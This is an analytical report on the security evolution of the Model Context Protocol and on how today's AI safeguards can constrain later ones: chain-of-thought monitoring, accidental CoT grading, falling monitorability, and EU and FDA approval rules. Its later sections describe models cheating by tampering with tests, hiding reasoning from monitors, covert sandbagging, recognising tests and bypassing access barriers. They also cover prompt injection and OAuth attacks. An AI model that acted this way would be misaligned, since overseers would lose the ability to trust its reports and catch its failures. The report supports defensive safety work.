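Without a common interface, every agent needs a separate connector for every tool, so ten agents and fifty tools would need 500 connectors. With MCP, each agent and each tool needs only one, or 60 in total. The agent's connector, called the client, is part of the harness. The tool's connector, called the server, may be a small program on the user's computer or a web service.

Suppose a company's code repository has an MCP server, and a user asks an agent to delete old branches:

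1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in English and a schema, which is a formal description of the inputs the tool accepts. One of the tools deletes a branch.
2. The harness passes the descriptions to the model and checks the call that the model writes.
3. The client sends the call to the server as a structured message.
4. The server deletes the branch and returns a result.

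MCP standardises the messages in steps 1, 3 and 4. A product maker can improve the check in step 2 without coordinating with anyone else. But proof of who is making the call in step 3, or a record of provenance in step 4, works only if the client and the server agree on its format.

### From no authorization to optional authorization

The launch version of MCP had no authorization rules. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to MCP's origins as a tool for local connections. A local server runs with the user's own permissions and nobody can reach it over the network, so a login would add little protection. Once developers began putting servers on the web, anyone who found an unprotected server's address could use its tools.

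In March 2025, a new version of the protocol added rules based on OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access. The user logs in to a service and approves a token for the client, which never handles the password. The token can permit reading branches but not deleting them, and the service can revoke it. The rules described how a server should authorize users but did not require authorization. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that authentication was still technically optional.

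According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2025), the March version also let servers label tools as read-only or destructive. A harness could use these labels to ask the user only before destructive calls. But the server supplies the label, so a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only.

The same version replaced the way clients and servers exchange messages over the web, which Hermes MCP's *MCP Protocol Upgrade Guide* marked as a breaking change. In August 2025, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 95 of 341 clients supported the new method, so most could not have used a server that supported only that method.

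The June 2025 version of the protocol tied each token to one server. The client has to name the server it wants a token for, and the server has to reject tokens meant for other servers, so a malicious server that receives a user's token can't use it to access another server that follows the rule.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) also lists structured tool output, which lets a server declare the format of its results. In an example from Speakeasy's *MCP release notes*, a tool that looks up a user returns separate fields for the name, email address and status. A safeguard could then compare the email field with a list of approved recipients, without searching for the address in a paragraph of text. CaMeL needs such declarations to plan its programs. Because the declarations are optional, they didn't break existing software, but a safeguard can't rely on servers to provide them.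 The June version did break software that sent several requests in one batch, a feature that the March version had added twelve weeks earlier.

### A safeguard that needed its own repair

OAuth also requires the login service to know which client is asking for access. A client's developer can't register by hand with thousands of servers, so the March 2025 version recommended dynamic client registration, in which a client registers itself on first contact.

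An attacker can also register a client, list their own web address as the destination for login codes, and send a victim a link to the login page. If the victim approves the request, the service sends the attacker a code that can give access to the victim's account.

Zhou and colleagues were able to fully test 119 of 1,118 servers that advertised OAuth with dynamic registration. All 119 had at least one security flaw, and 96.6% had a flaw in the registration step. These percentages may not hold for the other servers. Still, the results show that a shared standard can lead many servers to adopt a weak safeguard, just as it can lead many to have none.

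In the November 2025 version, the preferred method became for a client to identify itself by a web address where its developer publishes the client's details, which an attacker can't easily change. Dynamic registration remained as a fallback, so existing clients kept working. The July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration, meaning that new software should avoid it. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) gives July 2027 as the earliest date for its removal. If it is removed then, it will have been in the standard for 28 months.

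The other changes in November were smaller. Servers had to refuse web requests with an invalid origin, which helps stop a hostile website from using a visitor's browser to reach a server on the visitor's machine. The November version also added an experimental feature for long-running tasks, which later caused problems.

### The version of July 2026

The 28 July 2026 version was the protocol's largest revision since launch. Software using an older version still works, but moving it to the new one may require substantial changes.

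| Change | Safeguard it makes easier | Software that has to change |
|---|---|---|
| No sessions | Checks that need only the current request | Clients and servers that rely on the opening handshake or a session number |
| Tool name outside the message body | Gateways that block or log calls by tool | Clients that don't send the new headers |
| Questions to the user without an open connection | Confirmation before a destructive step | Servers that send such questions separately |
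| Stricter authorization | Protection against misdirected login codes | Clients that reuse credentials between login services |
| Extensions framework | Optional safeguards with their own versions | Software built on the experimental tasks feature |
| Deprecation policy | Orderly removal of risky features | Software that uses features due for removal |

In the old design, the client and server began with a handshake, in which they agreed on a protocol version and stated which features they supported. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. Either one machine had to handle all of those requests, or the operator's machines had to share session data. Large operators found this expensive. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that at Hugging Face, a single tool call could generate more than 100 protocol messages.

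In the new version, each request carries the protocol version and the client's abilities, and any of the operator's machines can handle it. A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to send back. This creates a new risk because, as the Agentic AI Foundation warns, knowing a basket's identifier doesn't prove that the caller may use it. The server therefore has to check ownership on every call. A prompt injection might also replace the identifier with another one, since it passes through the model's input.

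The new headers are the most useful change for adding safety methods later. A header is a short label sent with a web request, outside its main content. Clients now have to put the request type and the tool's name in headers, so a gateway can block every call to the branch-deletion tool without reading the content. Servers have to reject a request if its headers and content don't match. Otherwise, an attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and call a dangerous one in the content.

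The tool's name doesn't include the branch the agent is trying to delete. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog lists support for copying chosen inputs into headers, so a gateway could allow deletions in a test repository and block them elsewhere. If the inputs aren't in the headers, the gateway still has to read the message.

A server can also pause a call to ask the user a question, which it returns as the call's result. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company that already ran its server without sessions, said this would let its tools ask for confirmation before a query deletes data (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Supabase couldn't easily add this safeguard under the old design, which needed a connection that stayed open.

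The stricter authorization rules address mix-up attacks, a problem that grows with the number of servers a client uses. In these attacks, a malicious login service tricks the client into handing over a code that an honest service issued. Clients must now check the issuer's name before they exchange a code for a token, but only if the response includes a name. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the draft version, a future version will expect clients to reject responses without one. This gives login services time to adapt, but the check doesn't protect clients when a service leaves the name out.

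### Room for later changes

An extension is an optional addition to the protocol with its own name and version number. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) gives the example of a client that declares in its request that it can display an interactive weather map. Safeguards can also be added as extensions. One official extension lets a company's IT staff decide centrally which servers employees can connect to.

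Developers could add a provenance format in the same way, which would be close to what Gamba and Fusari call augmenting. But an extension works only if both the client and the server support it. A client that required a provenance extension would lose access to every server without it, while a client that treated it as optional would get unlabelled data from those servers.

The tasks feature shows why it helps to keep experiments separate from the main protocol. It entered the protocol in November 2025, and production use revealed that it needed a redesign. Eight months later it became an extension, and developers who had built on the first version had to rewrite their software.

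The deprecation policy requires at least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it. For active security risks, the minimum is 90 days (Real Python, 2026). Sampling, which lets a server request text from the client's model, is among the first features marked for removal. Jaiswal explains that it complicated trust between server and client. Server developers now have time to replace sampling, but clients remain exposed to any weakness in it while they keep it enabled.

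### The text, the libraries and the servers

The specification itself can change fairly quickly. The project set out its plan to remove sessions in December 2025, froze the draft on 21 May 2026 and published the final text on 28 July.

Most developers use a library, a package of ready-made code that handles the protocol, rather than implementing the specification themselves. The four main libraries, for Python, TypeScript, Go and C#, supported the new version on the day of its release and remained compatible with older software. Microsoft (2026) promised that upgrading the C# library would not stop developers from connecting to their existing clients and servers. A client can try the new version first and fall back to the old handshake if that fails, and some commercial gateways translate between versions.

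The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* concludes that the ecosystem adopted the new version "almost immediately". Its evidence comes from large vendors. GitHub, for instance, updated its server before the official release and removed its session store. It also stopped inspecting the content of every request, because the headers now contained the information it needed for logging and for detecting leaked secrets.

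A random sample gives a very different result. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 entries from about 31,000 eligible web servers in the official MCP registry. On 24 October and again on 24 November, they sent each server one request in the new form and one in the old, without logging in. In November, the responses from 549 servers showed which form they supported, and 400 of those servers (73%) supported only the old one. The 95% interval is 59% to 82%, after allowing for the many entries that share an operator.

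Among the 540 servers whose version could be identified in both October and November, the share supporting only the old form fell from 78% to 73%. Of the 422 that were recorded as supporting only the old form in October, 27 supported the new one by November. Sixteen of these were under a single domain and had rejected the October request because it lacked a login, so they may already have supported the new form. Among the 386 old-form servers with a clear October response, 10 added the new form.

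If those monthly rates stayed constant, half of the servers that support only old versions would still support only old versions after about 10 months at the higher rate, or 26 months at the lower one. Two observations can't establish a long-term rate. The specification sets no date for retiring old versions, so nothing forces the remaining operators to upgrade.

A client that dropped the old handshake today would lose access to nearly three quarters of the sampled servers whose version was visible. As long as clients keep it, some of their requests will lack the new headers, so a gateway has to inspect the content of those messages, block them or translate them.

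Earlier figures on versions are less reliable. In April 2026, Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reported that 89.4% of 12,520 services used the March 2025 version and 0.7% used the November 2025 one. But Censys mistakenly described the March version as the latest. If its scanner requested that version, servers that also supported newer ones would have accepted it. When Wang and colleagues requested the November 2025 version, 338 of the 523 servers that completed the old handshake accepted it, and 17 responded with the launch version.

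### How many servers require a login

Researchers measuring authorization have found servers in several ways. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines that index internet-connected machines, found 28,715 candidates and confirmed 7,973 live servers by sending a test message. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* used one of those search engines for an earlier scan and checked a sample by hand. Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) combined eleven sources, including registries and scan databases, in July 2026. Sohail's *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tried 179 servers from two registries and reached 76.

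| Source | Servers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 119 of 1,862 found | All listed their tools without a login |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 40.6% had no authentication, 30.5% used OAuth and 29.0% used a fixed token or key |
| Padilla | 414 of 640 found | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| Sohail | 76 | 53 of 56 on one hosting platform required a login, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere |

These figures don't form a trend, because the studies found their servers differently and measured different things. Padilla's 91.8% can include servers protected by a fixed key, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is the 69.5% without OAuth, not the 40.6% without any authentication.

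An open server isn't always a mistake, since a public weather service may not need a login. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations. But one, which a company had meant to keep internal, let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records.

Many servers also disappear before anyone would have updated them. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan were gone three days later. The protocol's security may therefore depend more on the default settings of new servers than on persuading the owners of old ones to upgrade.

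### What the shared interface gained and lost

Sohail's comparison is the best support for the view that one fix can reach many systems. The hosting platform, Smithery, puts a common login in front of the servers it hosts, so their developers don't have to build one. The sample is small, and careful developers may be more likely to choose such a platform, but the common login plausibly explains much of the difference. Similarly, once library maintainers add the issuer check, every client built on an updated library can use it, whereas the developers of 500 separate connectors would each have to write their own.

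Systems that use a common interface also inherit its omissions. The protocol initially lacked authorization, and it still has another gap. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the registry keeps no version history of tool definitions, so a server can change what a tool does under the same name without leaving a record in the registry. A user who approved a harmless tool may therefore end up using one that behaves differently.

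Correcting an early design choice can be disruptive, as the removal of sessions shows. InfoQ (2026) quotes a developer who wrote that sessions were "clearly wrong" in retrospect, and others had reached the same conclusion about older network protocols. The designers could probably have avoided some of the disruption by launching with an extensions framework and a deprecation policy, since neither requires predicting a particular safeguard. Whether they should have required OAuth from the start is harder to judge, because it would have protected more web servers but might also have discouraged the developers who made the protocol popular.

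MCP's history can't settle that question, because no similar protocol launched with strict authorization and reached the same size. It also can't show that separate connectors would have been safer, since nobody has measured how many of them lack a login. It does show that same-day support in the main libraries isn't enough to get most public servers to switch within four months.

Even that finding is about servers rather than the calls they handle. GitHub's server may handle more calls than thousands of neglected registry entries, so most calls could already use the new version even though most servers do not. The studies also largely miss servers inside company networks, where one team can order an upgrade. However, the July version gave operators a financial reason to upgrade, because they could stop paying for session stores. A change that improved only safety would not save them money,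 so it could easily spread more slowly.

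## How present safeguards can limit later ones

The Model Context Protocol still supports its weak method of registering clients, but developers can already use a better one. Other safeguards are harder to correct later. Training a model to satisfy a monitor may make the monitor useless. Developers who rely on readable reasoning may lose a main source of evidence when models stop writing their reasoning down. Where the law requires an assessment before a product is sold, even a change that makes the product safer can trigger a new assessment.

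### Training on what a monitor reads

A chain of thought is useful to a monitor as long as training hasn't rewarded the model for hiding things there. Suppose a model can earn a reward of 0.6 for honest work on a hard programming task, or 1.0 for cheating by tampering with the tests. The developer decides to subtract 0.8 from the reward each time a monitor detects the model writing about cheating.

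| What the model does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Penalizing a model when a monitor flags cheating makes flagged cheating worse for the model than honest work, but cheating that the monitor misses still earns the most reward. Training could push the model towards either honest work or undetected cheating. The monitor can't show which, because it stops raising alarms in both cases. A probe or any other detector would have the same problem if its score fed into the reward.

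Developers therefore try to avoid basing rewards on chains of thought. In 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded them during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The language models that scored each attempt at a task had been able to read the reasoning. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

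OpenAI investigated whether the grading had done any damage and showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (CoT stands for chain of thought) discusses several kinds of evidence:

- OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't read it but had slightly different instructions.
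- It measured how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the affected models' reasoning, and found no sign of a large decline.
- It ran experiments that deliberately exposed reasoning to training pressure. All but one affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties that OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effect. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence reduced its extra concern about deploying these models by about 80%.

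The rest of its concern is partly about precision. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could easily miss a 1% change caused by reading the reasoning. Redwood Research made a rough calculation that assumed ten trillion tokens of training, with 1.5% of it affected and 1% of the affected scores changed:

10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

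This is only 0.015% of the assumed total, but it could still be more training than almost any published experiment on the subject has used. OpenAI treats the real total as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't replace the assumption with a true figure.

The experiments also measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but a model might learn to leave out rare mentions of a harmful goal long before its general tone changed. Redwood Research put the chance that the accident had taught the models to suppress such mentions at about 3%. Even if it had, Redwood expected a model's reasoning to reveal most harmful actions as the model carried them out. The greater loss would be of earlier evidence that the model had bad goals, which developers could use to correct it or decide not to release it.

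The effect could also carry over to later models, because developers often train new models partly on text from older ones, and a new model might inherit the habit of leaving things out. Training on final answers alone can also change the chain of thought. Redwood Research thinks these two effects may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, so keeping reasoning out of the reward isn't enough to protect it.

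A developer can still reserve some signals for monitoring and use others for training, but must then leave some visible misbehaviour unpunished or correct it less directly, such as with the advice data in *Teaching Claude Why*. Reserving the chain of thought for monitoring is probably worthwhile, because developers have few other ways to learn why a model did something.

### Depending on reasoning that people can read

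OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* examines whether reading a model's reasoning could become a main layer of control for future AI systems. It introduces 13 evaluations with 24 test environments to measure how well this works. In one type, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether a monitor can tell when the hint changed the model's answer. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81.

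Early results on a related question, whether models can deliberately control what they write in their reasoning, were encouraging. Models that can't should find it hard to mislead a monitor. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning only 0.3% of the time when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

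Six months later, however, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time when its chains of thought were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The March figure isn't directly comparable, because longer reasoning is harder to control, but the difference between Astra and Sol is large at the same length.

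Astra also relies less on written reasoning than Sol does. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics problems at 50% reliability, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

Astra did better than Sol on most tests of alignment. In one set of tests, where the model ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In simulated office work without instructions about when to ask for confirmation, 18.8% of Sol's tasks had an unintended harmful outcome, compared with 3.4% of Astra's.

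But monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra at most reasoning lengths. Astra tended to write less and leave out evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes it wrote almost nothing. Most of the gap closed when it reasoned at greater length. OpenAI is fairly confident that directly grading the reasoning did not cause the change. Control rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning, so ordinary progress may weaken this kind of monitoring even if developers never train against it.

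Lower monitorability also makes the better alignment results harder to interpret. Researchers read a model's reasoning partly to find out whether it behaved well only because it recognised a test. In a simulation of past coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If future models recognise tests without mentioning it in their reasoning, good results will be weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use.

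#### What actions and activations can replace

OpenAI compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Action-only monitors did better on Astra than on Sol, though part of the difference came from a task in which Astra hid confidential figures less skilfully than Sol did. Monitors that read both generally did worse on Astra.

Actions are good evidence when the harm is obvious. In one test, researchers told Astra to attack a forbidden system. Just learning that a monitor was reading its reasoning made Astra write less, and the monitor that read only the reasoning missed some attacks. A monitor that could also read Astra's actions caught every successful attack.

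Actions are much weaker evidence of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, because a deliberate mistake can look the same as an honest one. When researchers told Astra to answer questions wrongly and hide it, the reasoning-only monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra.

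Astra could solve difficult mathematics problems in the middle of unrelated coding work, but it couldn't hide the necessary reasoning from a monitor that read everything. It therefore seems able to evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning. This limit is reassuring, but it will be less so for future models if the range of such tasks keeps growing.

| What the safeguard reads | If the model writes less reasoning | If the developer replaces the model | A failure it may miss |
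|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | It loses evidence | It needs a new model that also reasons in readable text | Harm that requires little reasoning |
| Actions | It still works | It needs retesting | Deliberate underperformance |
| Activations | It may still work | The developer has to refit it | Behaviour unlike its training examples |

One safeguard, auto mode's classifier, reads actions but not reasoning. OpenAI is investigating training that encourages models to confess misbehaviour, and activation monitoring, which could help with thoughts that a model doesn't write down. When it released Astra, OpenAI also called for "alignment auditing techniques beyond examining the model's chain of thought".

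These alternatives aren't yet good enough to replace readable reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, who wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now." OpenAI has said it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond some limit, which it did not quantify, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

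If OpenAI keeps to such a limit, it may have to reject a more capable or better-behaved model because the model's reasoning is too hard to monitor. A competitor without a limit could release a similar model, so Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, argued that AI companies should agree on shared limits. So far, OpenAI's dependence on monitoring has not prevented a release, since the company judged Astra's alignment good enough to release it anyway.

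Customers who depend on readable reasoning are in a weaker position because they can't choose how the next model reasons. The AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks. A customer whose monitor reads those summaries could lose most of its evidence after a model update, even without changing its own software. A monitor that also stores and reads tool calls would still have those calls to examine.

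### Approval tied to one version

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider has to carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. The 2024 text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The July 2026 amendments changed parts of that article, but the page doesn't yet include them.

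Under the current definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a later change is a substantial modification if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Splitting an integral agent into modules to make it safer could therefore require a new assessment.

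The legal effect of improving a single safeguard is less clear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, lists new filters, changed safety thresholds and changes to the underlying model among those that could alter a system's risks. But existing EU guidance on product safety focuses on changes that create a new hazard or increase risk, which a better filter would not normally do. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question in June.

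A new assessment may also be less work than the first. Under existing EU guidance, as CERRE explains, a company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a change leaves unaffected. For many high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider conducts the assessment itself and doesn't have to wait for an outside body. With a modular design, a company that replaces only a sandbox behind a stable interface can reasonably argue for reusing many of its old test results. That argument is harder to make when the company replaces the model.

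Customers may have more reason to hesitate to add safeguards, because a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Even if a hook makes it easy to add a new guardrail to a hiring agent, the customer's lawyers could advise against it.

These rules do not fully apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their designs change significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

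Under this exemption, a company with an older hiring agent could avoid the new requirements by leaving its design unchanged, even if a redesign would make it safer. The requirements have not taken effect, so nobody can yet measure how many companies will postpone safety work to keep the exemption.

#### Approving changes in advance

Companies can reduce this problem by planning for changes before the first assessment. The definition of a substantial modification excludes changes foreseen in that assessment. Article 43 also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. CERRE points out that providers therefore have to decide how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but may cover more updates later.

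The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks a manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission each time.

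For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans could plan to retrain it on images from new hospitals and specify the accuracy it must reach before release. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Manufacturers can already use the final guidance, which dates from August 2025. It is not legally binding, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, and it applies only to medical devices, so it doesn't cover coding agents.

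The FDA examines the plan, while a European provider that assesses its own hiring software would judge its own plan. The American approach therefore offers more outside scrutiny but requires a review before sale. Under both systems, a company has to foresee a change to plan for it, which is difficult if nobody has invented the safety method yet. A plan could perhaps describe a replaceable part, such as a filter, and the tests that any replacement must pass. Regulators might reasonably reject the plan if that description covered almost anything.

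Advance approval can also make unsafe changes too easy. In an example from CERRE, one hospital AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff that a patient is getting worse. An approved update improves the first system for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean. The second system may then send worse alerts even though nobody has changed it. This example illustrates Leveson's point about safety and suggests that a plan should include tests of the connected systems as well as the updated one.

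### Safeguards that widen later choice

Some safeguards make later ones easier to add. OpenAI discovered the accidental grading because it built a detector and had records of earlier training to run it on. Without those records, it might have prevented new mistakes but never learned which released models earlier mistakes had affected.

Stored records of past work can also help a company test a new model before relying on it. To simulate internal coding work, OpenAI took past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending. A language model simulated the tools' responses, sometimes by running code in a reconstructed workspace. To check realism, OpenAI had another model pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose Astra's simulated session 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell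 the two apart. OpenAI could run this simulation only because it had kept the conversations and enough information to rebuild the files.

The ability to pause work also makes it easier to add safeguards later. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards and let that work resume once it met them. If a company can't stop a job without losing it, managers will be more reluctant to interrupt it for a safety change. Rollback lets a company return to an earlier version if a new safeguard fails.

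Staged access gives a company time to learn about a system before many people depend on it. OpenAI restricted its own staff's first use of Astra, then released it to selected organisations before other customers. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also announced plans to loosen some cybersecurity safeguards in the following weeks so that defenders could do more with the model. Loosening a restriction is usually easier than imposing one after customers have built products that it would break.

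However, a stage has to last long enough to be useful. The Stack reported that OpenAI planned to offer Astra to all paying subscribers within days of giving it to the first organisations. That may be enough time to find common faults, but probably not a failure that occurs once in a million sessions.

Measures such as logs and pause buttons give only partial protection until a better method is available. A log doesn't stop an agent from deleting a branch, and a pause button is useless if nobody notices the problem. Logs also let developers decide later how to use recorded failures, but training a model on all of them leaves none for testing it.

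### A choice over two periods

Paying more for a safeguard now can be worthwhile if it keeps a later option open. Suppose a developer can choose between two safeguards that protect users equally well this year. Safeguard A costs 10 but blocks a method that may become useful next year. Safeguard B costs 14 and leaves that method open. If the developer turns out to need the method, it will be worth 20, net of its own costs.

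Safeguard A could be a penalty on what a model writes in its reasoning, and B a slower way of correcting the same behaviour with other training data. Let p be the chance that the developer will need the later method. The expected values are:

Value of A = −10

Value of B = −14 + 20p

B is better when 20p is greater than 4, so p has to exceed 20%.

| Chance of needing the later method | Value of A | Value of B | Better choice |
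|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | −12 | A |
| 20% | −10 | −10 | Equal |
| 50% | −10 | −4 | B |

The result changes if the developer can undo A. Suppose removing A next year would reduce the total value by 8. A developer who chose A could then remove it to gain the method worth 20, for a net gain of 12, so A's value becomes −10 + 12p. B is now better only if p exceeds 50%. A rule in the harness may be easy to remove, but a trained habit may not be.

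Present harm can also outweigh the benefit of keeping a later method open. If B's weaker protection of users allowed additional harm worth 6 this year, p would again have to exceed 50%. If B had only an even chance of keeping the method open, perhaps because readable reasoning is disappearing anyway, the threshold in the original example would rise from 20% to 40%.

Engineers can reasonably estimate the costs of A and B, although companies seldom publish them. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of needing a method that doesn't exist, or what it would be worth. It is also hard to know whether A would block it. Redwood Research's 3%, for instance, is an expert's judgement about one possible effect of one accident, and no experiment has measured it. Collingridge's dilemma also applies here, since better estimates may arrive only after A has become expensive to replace.

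If models write down less of their reasoning, developers will be more likely to need another auditing method, and that method will also be worth more. An estimate that treats this probability and value as independent would undervalue B.

The calculation can still help a team with only a rough idea of p. If its members disagree about whether the chance is 30% or 70%, they should all prefer B with these figures. If their estimates run from 5% to 40%, the choice depends on which estimate is right, and they may do better to look for a version of A that is easier to remove.
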